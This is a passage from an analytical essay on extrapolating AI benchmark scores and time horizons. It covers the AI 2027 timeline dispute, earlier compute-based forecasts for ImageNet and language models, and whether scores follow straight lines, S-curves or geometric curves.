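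Even if each step is shorter than the last, the gap may never close. Suppose the second step takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on. At first this is a much sharper acceleration than 10 percent a step. But the total time, $T(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots)$, grows slowly without limit, so the gap never closes. Ten thousand steps take 9.8 times as long as the first one. A steady 10 percent reduction, by contrast, closes the gap in a finite time. Data on the first few steps would do little to settle which pattern holds in the long run, and the best-known dispute about such a forecast was over this question.

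### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people within a few years. One of its supporting forecasts, by Lifland and others, estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does all the programming work of the company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. The forecast's simpler version extrapolates time horizon as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

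Time horizon has no maximum, so here the steps are doublings of a score instead of reductions of a gap. The geometric series is the same. In the median case the horizon at 80 percent reliability starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland put 45 percent probability on each later doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last, and 45 percent on a constant doubling time. Write $H_0$ for the starting horizon, $T_0$ for the first doubling time and $\alpha$ for the reduction. In the shrinking case the horizon after time $t$ is

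$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at $t = T_0/\alpha$. With the median values, this happens 45 months after the start. The table compares the two cases for several targets, without the speed-up the forecast adds for AI's help with research.

| Horizon at 80% reliability | Months with constant doublings | Months with shrinking doublings |
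|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5 working months | 45 | 29 |
| 10 working years | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 working years | 103 | 41 |
| Infinite | never | 45 |

The first two targets are the thresholds for a superhuman coder that the two main forecasters chose. They differ by a factor of 80, which shifts the forecast by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by under eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. With shrinking doubling times, the choice of threshold matters little, and the forecast depends almost entirely on $T_0$ and $\alpha$. For instance, halving $\alpha$ to 5 percent increases the time until the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 90.

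In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticized the forecast on this point. The starting horizon $H_0$ doesn't appear in $T_0/\alpha$, so a system with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. After that day, the formula gives complex numbers. titotal accepted that such a curve might still be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for this particular curve and for a 10 percent reduction that the original model treated as certain.

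The data can't provide that evidence. titotal fitted the shrinking-doubling curve to the eleven points in METR's series at the time, then fitted a different accelerating curve with the same number of free parameters. The two fits were almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second gave a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves through the data, each with some rationale for which points to trust, and got arrival dates for the superhuman coder that ranged from within a year to never.

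The AI Futures Project replied at length in December with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). The nanosecond objection has a good answer. If doublings get easier as systems become more capable, the doubling time depends on the horizon, not the date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve later. The seemingly absurd result came from changing only the starting horizon. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is 36 doublings short of 15 minutes. Extending the series back that far gives a doubling time of about 16 years, and the horizon would take 163 years to reach infinity.

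The group's main argument for shrinking doublings is that horizons must eventually become infinite. METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so a system that could do every task people can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon by definition. If developers build such a system with finite effective compute, its horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, since people given unlimited time could accomplish almost anything. The group answered that the horizon compares AI with people and doesn't measure ability on problems that neither can solve.

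The definition implies an infinite horizon for such a system, but the argument only shows that growth must accelerate at some point before the system arrives. Growth could stay exponential until just before then. The group concedes that this is conceivable but thinks an earlier acceleration is more likely.

A second argument, meant to cover the earlier period, is that getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes many separate bits of knowledge, while getting from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction. Those skills carry over from one long task to another. titotal suspected the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. titotal also asked what could take a system from thousand-year to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks, as the median curve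 implies, when compute, data and staff would barely change in that time. As the table shows, both thresholds come earlier, so the forecast doesn't depend on that stretch. The objection about examples is harder to dismiss because it applies to horizons of weeks and months, where the forecast requires the acceleration to be under way.

The critique by titotal led the group to a bug in the code for AI's contribution to research, and fixing it alone delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by nine months. That fix, corrections prompted by another critic, and some of the group's own corrections together moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent. The group describes revisions of this size as normal in a young field. *Analyzing a critique of the AI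 2027 timeline forecasts*, a response from outside the group, traces much of the disagreement to how closely a model ought to match past data, and argues that titotal demands too close a match. But if several curves match the data equally well, requiring a closer match wouldn't help choose between them either.

Lifland has since become more confident that doublings will shrink. He told AXRP that he now puts the chance at about 90 percent, with wide uncertainty about how strongly, and that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is one of the method's two biggest limitations. He set the rate partly by judging how much easier long doublings are than short ones, without looking at the consequences. His answers implied that each doubling takes 93 percent as much as the last when he compared hours with weeks, and 70 percent when he compared weeks with years. If those ratios were constant,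 the curve would reach infinity after 14 times what the first doubling takes in one case and 3.3 times in the other, so these intuitions leave the date very uncertain. The group settled on a median of 92 percent, which gives 12.5 times.

The AI Futures Project models the horizon as a function of effective compute. In its model, an infinite horizon takes a finite number of tenfold increases in effective compute, 12.5 times as many as the first doubling of the horizon takes. If the next doubling takes five and a half to six months, as the group estimated in December 2025, and effective compute keeps growing at its present rate, the horizon would become infinite in about six years. A slowdown in that growth of the kind Whitfill and colleagues describe would lengthen the wait, and if growth stopped before the last of those increases, the horizon would never become infinite.

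Researchers can test Lifland's account early. Current systems succeed less often as tasks get longer. If new systems are acquiring the general skills that long tasks need, that decline should become less steep with each generation. Lifland told AXRP that this doesn't seem to be happening yet.

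## How well did earlier extrapolations turn out?

Researchers were extrapolating error rates to human level and beyond before GPT-3, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. The researchers measured scale in different ways and mostly assumed that errors could fall to zero, and both choices affected the results.

### Baidu's forecast for five tasks

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, estimated how much more data and how much larger models five tasks would need to reach targets that experts considered desirable. The three worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and wanted to tell hardware designers what was coming. They started from curves that earlier work had measured by training networks on growing amounts of data. On these curves, the error $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of training examples $m$:

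$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha m^{-b}.$$

This is a geometric model with data on the scale axis and a perfect score as the ceiling. To compare it with the other forecasts, we convert data into compute. Hestness and colleagues found that the number of parameters needed for a data set of size $m$ grows roughly as $m^p$. The compute used to process one example is proportional to the number of parameters, so training compute grows as $m^{1+p}$, and the exponent for compute is $b/(1+p)$. For image classification, $b$ is 0.309 and $p$ is 0.57. A tenfold increase in data therefore closes 51 percent of the gap, and a tenfold increase in compute closes 36 percent.

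The last two columns of the table are computed in the same way from the published figures. The text entries are losses, in bits per character or nats per word (a nat is 1.44 bits).

| Task | Best result at the time | Target | Data needed | Compute needed | Gap closed per tenfold compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Image classification | 19.4% errors | 5% | 81× | 970× | 36% |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% errors | 4% | 33× | 220× | 35% |
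| Translation | 28% errors | 12% | 750× | 68,000× | 16% |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 971× | 440,000× | 11% |
| Predicting words | 3.37 nats | 2.48 nats | 100× | 2,300× | 9% |

Hestness and colleagues thought that the image and speech targets might not be far off. One pass through the image data would take about three months on a single chip, or less than a day on about a hundred. Language looked much harder, because a single pass on one chip would take 84 years for the word model and 9,600 years for the character model.

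Language models soon used more compute than these projections required. Multiplying the projected number of training steps by the operations in each step gives about 3.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for one pass of the word model. A year later, GPT-3 used nine times as many. The character model's 9,600 years equal 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4 used in the MMLU example above.

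However, the Baidu language forecasts were for recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time, while GPT-3 is a transformer, which processes all the tokens of a training passage in parallel. Hestness and colleagues had urged chip designers to pay more attention to recurrent networks. They had also warned that it was hard to predict which designs would matter, and they left changes in design out of their curves.

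The language targets were also a problem, because Hestness and colleagues set them near the estimated floor for English text but extrapolated with a curve that has no floor. Such a curve passes through the target, but one with its floor there would never reach it.

The image forecast was too optimistic. By 2020 the best error rate had fallen to 11.5 percent. On the Baidu curve, reaching that rate takes 5.4 times the usual 1.2 million labelled images, but the leading model, Google's NoisyStudent, had only the usual number. It used self-training, in which one network labels extra images and the next learns from those labels too. In 2022 Google's CoCa reached an error rate of 9.0 percent after training on billions of images, whereas the Baidu curve reaches 5 percent with 103 million. Most of CoCa's images had noisier labels than the hand-labelled ones behind the curve, so the comparison isn't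 exact. Still, a curve that ignores the floor will tend to be too optimistic.

### Thompson's forecast for ImageNet

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) were much more pessimistic about the same image test, ImageNet, in which a system sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They collected 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks, and compared the error rates of published models with the computing power used.

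They first worked out a best case from statistical theory, in which prediction error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples. In very large deep learning networks, the number of parameters has to grow with the number of examples, so compute grows as the square of the number of examples. Error can then fall no faster than the fourth root of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute closes at most 44 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

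The published ImageNet models did about half as well. Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of error and compute for 51 models and got an exponent of 0.11, which gives a closing fraction of 22 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 15 to 28 percent). Compute explained 43 percent of the variance in performance. Compute here means the number of operations in one pass through the network, because few papers reported enough to calculate the total for training.

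The projections required total training compute, approximated as the number of processors times their speed and running time. Only 13 ImageNet models had enough information for this estimate. The exponent fell to 0.07 and the closing fraction to 15 percent.

They then fitted a second curve to the same 13 models, in which one divided by the error rate rises by 0.87 with each tenfold increase in compute. On this curve, the closing fraction shrinks as the error rate falls. It is 9 percent when the error rate is 11.5 percent, 4 percent when the error rate is 5 percent, and less than 1 percent when the error rate is 1 percent. Thompson and colleagues call this the exponential form, because the compute needed grows exponentially with performance, and they call the constant-fraction curve polynomial. The two fit about equally well, explaining 48 and 45 percent of the variance respectively, although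 each fit explains a differently transformed error rate, but their projections differ greatly.

| ImageNet error rate | Operations, constant fraction | Cost | Operations, exponential form | Cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 11.5% (2020) | 10<sup>23</sup> | $10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | $10<sup>6</sup> |
| 5% | 10<sup>28</sup> | $10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> | $10<sup>19</sup> |
| 1% | 10<sup>37</sup> | $10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>129</sup> | $10<sup>112</sup> |

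The supplement includes a third curve, fitted to the 51 models and their operations per pass, in which the error rate falls by 6 percentage points with every tenfold increase in operations. This curve explains 36 percent of the variance, somewhat less than the constant-fraction curve. It reaches zero errors about five tenfold increases beyond AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. On the constant-fraction curve, reaching the target would take more than a hundred tenfold increases. The fit to past data gives little reason to prefer one forecast over the other.

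Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They presented the numbers as a measure of how much more efficient hardware and algorithms would have to become, and concluded that deep learning could not reach the targets along current trends. This has held up in the narrow sense that CoCa's 9.0 percent error rate is still well above the 5 percent target. The forecast for that target remains untested, because the projected 10<sup>28</sup> operations is about twenty times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. The broader claim that computing costs would soon constrain progress has held up less well so far, since training compute for frontier language models has continued to grow fivefold a year.

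When they added the year of publication to the ImageNet fit, they found that three years of better algorithms reduced error about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, algorithms alone would take fifteen years to match the five tenfold increases in compute needed to reach a 5 percent error rate. They doubted that the gain applied at the cutting edge, where new algorithms may need more compute.

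### Why the two image forecasts disagree

Both groups extrapolated a power law to a 5 percent error rate on the same test. To get there from 19.4 percent, compute has to grow by a factor of about 1,000 on the Baidu curve and more than 200 million at Thompson's closing fraction of 15 percent.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies gathered their data. The Baidu curves come from experiments that varied the data set but kept the type of network the same. Thompson and colleagues compared published models that differed in design, data and training, and their estimates of training compute also depended on how efficiently each team had used its hardware. Random errors in these estimates, which are plotted on the horizontal axis, flatten the fitted line. With only 13 models, this could make compute look much less useful than it was.

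The assumed ceiling also matters, most visibly in translation. The usual score, BLEU, measures the overlap between a machine's translation and human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Thompson and colleagues treated everything short of 100 as error, although they noted that even a human translator may not reach it. Their targets of 30 and 10 percent error therefore correspond to BLEU scores of 70 and 90, both above the ceiling of 55 that Finnveden assumed.

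At Thompson's exponent for translation, 0.02, a tenfold increase in compute closes 4.5 percent of the gap to a BLEU score of 100. For the tenfold increase that ends at 45.6, the best score at the time, this is a gain of 2.6 points. If the ceiling is 55 instead, the same gain closes 21 percent of the gap. The projection that a score of 70 would take 10<sup>32</sup> operations assumes a ceiling of 100, which makes progress look slow and allows a target that may be unreachable.

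### Finnveden's forecast from GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper gave forecasters better data, with scores from eight transformers of different sizes on the same tests. In December 2020, Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* grouped the tests into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescaled each score so that chance was 0 and his estimate of the maximum was 1. He gave each category equal weight in the average because the ten arithmetic tests, on which scores rose suddenly in the largest models, would otherwise have made the whole average seem to accelerate.

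Finnveden plotted the scores against loss instead of size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones could use efficiently. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a line through scores and sizes would have been too shallow. Loss avoids the problem if models with the same loss do equally well on tests, however they reached that loss. Finnveden accepted that assumption for average scores across tests and expected small deviations on individual tests.

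Finnveden used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to turn loss back into compute, but these laws contradict each other at large scale. One law gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and another gives the loss for a given model size and amount of data. Beyond about a trillion parameters, the first law implies less compute than a single pass over the required data would take. He therefore assumed that larger models would read each token exactly once.

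He then extended the scores with straight lines and with S-curves that run from 0 to 100 percent. On most categories he expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90 percent, because he thought progress would slow before then. The S-curves seemed to him a better median guess but somewhat pessimistic, because an S-curve has to start bending at 50 percent, while the points still looked quite straight and might stay that way up to 80 or 90. He called this speculation and said it could go either way.

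A made-up example shows how much depends on the last stretch. Suppose a score is 50 percent and rises 10 points with each tenfold step.

| Score | Steps needed on a straight line | Steps needed on an S-curve |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 11.5 |

Up to 80 percent, the choice of curve hardly matters. Near the top, the S-curve behaves like a geometric model, here one that closes about a third of the remaining gap each period, while the straight line rises past the maximum possible score.

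Finnveden thought that close-to-optimal scores would take at least 1,000 times as much training compute, costing around $1 billion in 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times as much had been enough, and thought that 100,000 to a million times as much, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion, more likely than not would be. He thought better software might cut that cost about tenfold, even after allowing for bottlenecks such as a shortage of text, and that cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years might cut it further, to $1–10 billion.

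### The checks with PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Google's PaLM provided the first test sixteen months later. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using eight times GPT-3's compute, or 0.9 orders of magnitude more. Google didn't report a comparable loss, so Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, inferred one from the model's size and data. He kept the S-curves that had been fitted to the GPT-3 models' results.

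PaLM's average score across categories was on the trend. Its scores on common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were too, but it did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and worse on answering factual questions, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to. This variation is consistent with Vance's failure to predict performance on single tasks from their past gains. Finnveden attached little importance to the average because weighting every category equally was arbitrary.

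PaLM was also an easy test because, as one commenter pointed out, Google had followed the scaling strategy of Kaplan and colleagues, so the continued trend was not very surprising. The result is decent evidence about the curve over one tenfold step, provided that developers keep training models in much the same way. However, Google claimed some improvements in training, and two years had passed since GPT-3. Finnveden thought that, after allowing for better algorithms, PaLM looked more like a result below the trend.

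By then the Chinchilla study had shown that the older way of dividing compute between model size and data was wasteful. Another commenter overlaid the scaling graphs from the two papers and estimated that the new method would get the same performance from a hundredth of the compute at large scale. Finnveden doubted the figure because the overlay left out his correction for the contradiction in the old laws, and because the two papers measured loss in ways that weren't comparable. But he agreed that models should now reach the forecast benchmark performance sooner.

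*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* became a series of three posts, the last from 2023. In that post, Finnveden converted the horizontal axis to the Chinchilla scaling law, which made the predicted dates earlier even before he added any new models. He also refitted the curves to include PaLM. The comparisons with PaLM-2 and GPT-4 therefore test the revised forecast and don't show how well the original would have done.

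The compute figures were uncertain as well. A press leak put PaLM-2 at 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies 7.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Finnveden considered values from about half to twice that, and PaLM-2's average performance was close to the trend at either end of that range. For GPT-4 he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. OpenAI had reported results on only four of the more than twenty tests in his collection, and GPT-4's average on those four was again on trend. It did better than expected on grade-school science questions, as expected on everyday events, and worse than expected on working out what pronouns refer to and on reading comprehension with arithmetic.

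That average may hide two errors that offset each other. PaLM-2 and GPT-4 were trained with better methods than GPT-3. Google's technical report on PaLM-2, quoted by Willison (2023), attributes some of the improvement over PaLM to careful data selection and efficient design, and notes that the largest PaLM-2 is much smaller than the largest PaLM. Better methods should have lifted the new models above a trend based on compute. Finnveden had expected this for GPT-4, and concluded that GPT-4 might be slightly below trend after accounting for it. If so, the curves were slightly too high near the maximum score, and better training offset the error. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from four tests that were already close to their maximum, and Finnveden called the extrapolation very noisy.

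A commenter objected to using S-curves and recommended a formula made of several power laws joined together. Finnveden replied that a practical version might fit a single power law to the scores above about 50 percent. This would assume that the speed at which models rise above chance level doesn't help predict how they approach the ceiling, which he found plausible. The approach amounts to using the geometric model for the upper half of the curve and discarding the rest, but he thought the data were too noisy to trust a line through the last few points.

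Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 1.8 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3. Finnveden had thought that near-maximum scores would probably take five or six, so the checks cover only about a third of the distance. In 2023 he estimated that a score of 90 percent was about one more order of magnitude away and 95 percent about three. That far out, the forecast depends mainly on the part of the curve that no model in his checks had reached.

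### How much did the compute axis miss?

Forecasters can test a curve without waiting for new models. In a back-test, they fit it only to smaller models' results, then measure how far its predictions are from the larger models' results. Owen's study for Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, back-tests BIG-bench and MMLU with 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, and treats averages and single tasks separately.

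The MMLU figures given earlier allow a small back-test. In 2020 a forecaster could have fitted a curve to the scores of the two largest versions of GPT-3, which give a closing fraction of 22 percent with a ceiling of 100. The table extends that curve to three later models, using their actual or estimated training compute.

| Model | Training operations | Predicted MMLU score | Actual score | Error (points) |
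|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gopher | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 47.1% | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Chinchilla | 5.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 47.3% | 67.6% | 20.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> (estimate) | 63.4% | 86.4% | 23.0 |

Chinchilla used only 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-3, and GPT-4 used about 55 times as much, yet the extrapolation errors for the two models are almost the same size. Nearly all of the error therefore appears within the first doubling of compute, so the distance extrapolated can't be the main cause.

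Some of the error comes from the slope of the curve. The measured closing fraction is too low because the smaller GPT-3 model scored barely above chance. The fraction from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is much higher, at 56 percent, and gives a rough upper limit on this error because it also includes whatever OpenAI learnt about training between the two models. Using it raises the prediction for Chinchilla from 47 to 54 percent, so the slope accounts for at most about 7 of the 20 points.

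The other 13 points or more come from things that raw compute doesn't measure, such as the choice of training text and Chinchilla's new balance between model size and data.

Using effective compute would not have corrected the forecast, because the forecaster would have had to guess the improvement in advance. Even in hindsight, the size of the improvement depends on the curve. The step from Gopher to Chinchilla was equivalent to a sevenfold increase in compute with a closing fraction of 22 percent, but to less than a doubling with 56 percent.

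## Do benchmark scores follow a constant fraction, an S-curve or a straight line?

Finnveden drew straight lines and S-curves through GPT-3's results, and the choice mattered little until scores came close to their maximum. A straight line gains the same number of points at every step of scale. An S-curve starts flat, is steepest halfway between chance level and the ceiling, and then flattens again. A geometric curve, the third candidate, is steepest at the start, where the gap is widest, and flattens from then on.

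Write $p$ for the score, rescaled so that chance is 0 and the ceiling is 1. The gap is then $1-p$, and the slopes of the three curves are

$$\text{line: } \frac{dp}{dn}=s, \qquad \text{geometric: } \frac{dp}{dn}=r(1-p), \qquad \text{S-curve: } \frac{dp}{dn}=k\,p(1-p),$$

where $n$ counts steps of scale and $s$, $r$ and $k$ are constants. (The S-curve here is the logistic one.) Its slope is the geometric slope with an extra factor of $p$, which holds back weak systems but hardly affects strong ones, so the two curves behave alike near the ceiling.

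These slopes suggest a test. For each curve, a different measure of progress should stay constant as the score rises.

| Progress per step | Straight line | Geometric curve | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | constant | shrinks | largest at 50% |
| Share of the gap closed | grows without limit | constant | grows, then levels off |
| Logits gained | smallest at 50% | shrinks | constant |

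### Why the middle of the range can't settle it

Suppose a system scores 40 percent and, two steps later, 60. With a ceiling of 100, all three curves can pass through both points.

| Steps after the first score | Straight line | S-curve | Geometric curve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | 20% | 22.9% | 10.0% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 77.1% | 73.3% |
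| 6 | 100% | 88.4% | 82.2% |
| 10 | above 100% | 97.5% | 92.1% |

Between the two scores, the curves differ by at most about one point. A score near 50 percent on a test with 1,000 questions has a sampling error of 1.6 points, and even with 10,000 questions the difference would be barely detectable. But the line reaches 95 percent after 5.5 steps, the S-curve after 8.3 and the geometric curve after 12.3. If a step is a tenfold increase in compute, reaching 95 percent takes several million times as much compute on the geometric curve as on the line.

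Scores from weaker systems make it easier to tell the three curves apart, because the geometric curve is far below the others two steps before the first score. But they don't help much with the forecast, because a geometric model that fits poorly near chance level may still fit well near the ceiling.

### When the slope itself changes

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula that joins several power laws smoothly together. They call each join a break. With one break, the formula is

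$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/w}\right)^{-c_1 w},$$

where $y$ is an error rate or a loss, $x$ is the scale and $a$ is the floor. The break happens around $x=d$, and a smaller $w$ makes it sharper. Well below $d$ the large bracket is close to 1, so the gap follows a power law with exponent $c_0$. Well above $d$ the exponent is $c_0+c_1$. If $c_0$ is 0.1 and $c_1$ is 0.2, for instance, each tenfold step closes 21 percent of the gap before the break and 50 percent after it.

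This is the geometric model when there is no break. The logistic S-curve is also a special case, with one break, $c_0=0$, $a=0$, $b=1$ and $c_1=1/w=k$, which makes the error rate $1/(1+(x/d)^k)$. The closing fraction then starts at zero and rises to a constant. So choosing between a geometric curve and an S-curve means deciding whether the data include a break.

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four older ones on published results. They fitted each formula to results from smaller training sets and used it to predict results for larger ones. The new formula gave the best prediction in 69 percent of 72 image-recognition cases and 75 percent of 20 language cases. A power law with a floor, which is the geometric model, was best in 4 percent of the image cases and 5 percent of the language cases. But the cases overlap a good deal. The 72 image cases combine only four image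 collections with six networks and three numbers of examples per category.

On ImageNet, the geometric model's predictions of the held-out error rate were typically off by 4 to 15 percent of its value, and the broken law's by about 1 percent or less. On language-model loss, the geometric model was already accurate to within 0.2 percent, leaving very little to improve. This fits the earlier evidence that power laws describe loss better than they describe test scores.

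Some of this advantage comes from extra flexibility. With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so only its predictions count as evidence. Even with one break, it has six constants, which is more than the number of data points behind many AI forecasts. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues against relying on any single best-fitting curve, including a broken law, because such extrapolations are inherently uncertain. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the broken law to several quantities that change at the same time, which makes it more widely applicable but gives the forecaster more to estimate.

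No formula can predict a sharp break that lies well beyond the largest model tested, even with better measurements of smaller models. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, and performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only after including results from training sets of at least 720 examples. When they simulated the task without noise, as if averaging infinitely many training runs, they still needed data up to 415 examples, which is roughly where the break occurs.

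### Three recent benchmarks

Developers of recent closed models rarely disclose training compute, so the next comparison uses calendar time instead. It tests whether the fraction of the remaining gap closed each month stays constant, as the geometric model predicts when effective compute grows exponentially. Because scores can also change over time for other reasons, such as training aimed at a particular test or more computation spent on each answer, the comparison tests the model as a way of forecasting dates and can't isolate the effect of training compute.

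ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-written questions from many fields. The table lists leading published scores, with an assumed ceiling of 100 percent.

| Benchmark and period | Score | Points per month | Gap closed per month | Logits per month |
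|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-AGI-2, May 2025 to February 2026 | 3.0% → 84.6% | 9.1 | 18% | 0.58 |
| ARC-AGI-2, February to July 2026 | 84.6% → 92.5% | 1.6 | 13% | 0.16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, July to September 2026 | 92.5% → 95.0% | 1.3 | 18% | 0.22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to May 2026 | 5% → 48% | 4.3 | 6% | 0.29 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, May to September 2026 | 48% → 97.6% | 12.4 | 54% | 0.95 |
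| Humanity's Last Exam (text only), about 20 months | 13.4% → 61.4% | 2.4 | 4% | 0.12 |

ARC-AGI-2 scores appear to fit the geometric model, but there are too few of them to rule out a straight line or an S-curve over the first nine months. The share of the gap closed each month stays between 13 and 18 percent, while the monthly gain falls sevenfold in points and by more than half in logits. The first nine-month interval spans almost the entire score range, including the part where the curves differ most. Halfway through it, a constant fraction implies a score of 61 percent, a straight line 44 and an S-curve 29. The 18 percent is an average over that interval, so it would be the same for all three paths.

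The average is also insensitive to the starting score. If the first system had scored 9 percent instead of 3, the monthly share would still be 18 percent, but the logit gain would drop from 0.58 to 0.45. The two curves are also hard to tell apart after February 2026, because the fractional rate at which the gap closes on an S-curve is proportional to the score, which rose only from 85 to 95 percent. The results support a roughly constant fraction over the last 15 points of the gap but provide little evidence about the first 85. The final monthly share of 18 percent is also imprecise. It would be 11 percent if the September score were one point lower and 27 percent if it were one point higher.

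On FrontierMath, progress sped up by all three measures. The gain in points nearly tripled and the gain in logits slightly more than tripled, while the share of the gap closed each month rose ninefold. The geometric model, which assumes that this share stays constant, does worst here. A forecaster who used it in May 2026, assuming the gap would keep closing by 6 percent a month, would have predicted a score of about 59 percent for September.

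However, between those dates, in June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the test's original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Errors in the old set may have kept scores down. If they capped scores at 60 percent, for example, the logit gains become 0.38 and 0.58 a month, which is much closer to the constant rate of an S-curve. With so few problems, a single answer can also change the result a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the last score as 98 percent, which corresponds to 42 of the 43. The share of the gap closed each month would have been 45 percent instead of 54 with one more mistake, and 100 percent with none.

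The table has only a starting and a final score for Humanity's Last Exam, and any of the curves can pass through both. Reaching 90 percent from the final score would take 12 months on the straight line, 15 on the S-curve and 33 on the geometric curve. A forecaster who reports only one of these figures is making a strong assumption about the curve.

Differences in test set-up can matter more than which curve the scores follow. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports a score of 62.7 percent on a newer ARC test, using ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI reports 99.9 percent for the same model. If the remaining gap shrank by 18 percent a month, as it did on ARC-AGI-2, going from the lower score to the higher one would take more than two years.

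New tests also make it harder to continue a series of scores. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, places the newer GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the HLE-Diamond test. Connecting those results to the older Humanity's Last Exam scores would require running the same models on both tests.

### A ceiling for MMLU-Pro

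*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) predicts that scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, will level off near 95 percent, with each further tenfold increase in compute adding only one to two points. The essay uses 90 percent as a rough marker for human-like general intelligence and concludes that scaling alone is not a useful way to reach it.

Shukla anchored the S-curve behind this claim to only two of the models on the chart, Llama 3 70B at about 10<sup>24</sup> operations and Claude 4.1 at about 10<sup>25</sup>. A logistic curve with an unknown ceiling has three constants, so two points can't determine it. He tried other families of curves and found that they agreed at high compute, but those curves also level off by construction. The uncertainty band on his chart shows only the effect of varying the scaling exponent.

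He also uses 0.34 from the Chinchilla study as the exponent for compute, but in that study it describes how loss falls as the number of parameters grows. When developers divide compute well between parameters and data, the exponent for compute is about 0.15. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute closes about 30 percent of the reducible loss, rather than the 54 percent implied by 0.34.

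The essay's own numbers don't fit a ceiling of 95 percent either. Shukla puts the slope at about 12 points per tenfold step when training compute is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and says that it falls by a factor of 3.6 with each further step. The total gain still to come is then

$$\frac{12}{\ln 3.6} \approx 9.4 \text{ points}.$$

His curve reaches 90 percent when compute reaches 10<sup>25</sup>, so it would level off around 99.4 percent. The next three steps would add about 6.8, 1.9 and 0.5 points, and only the second fits his "one to two points". The upper part of his curve is a geometric model with a closing fraction of 72 percent.

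An MMLU-Pro score clearly above 95 percent would refute the ceiling. The FrontierMath result already makes a general 95 percent limit for language models implausible, but faulty questions could still limit MMLU-Pro scores to that level. The FrontierMath result doesn't refute the narrower claim about scale alone, because developers also changed their training methods and the way models work through problems.

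### Combining many S-curves into one scale

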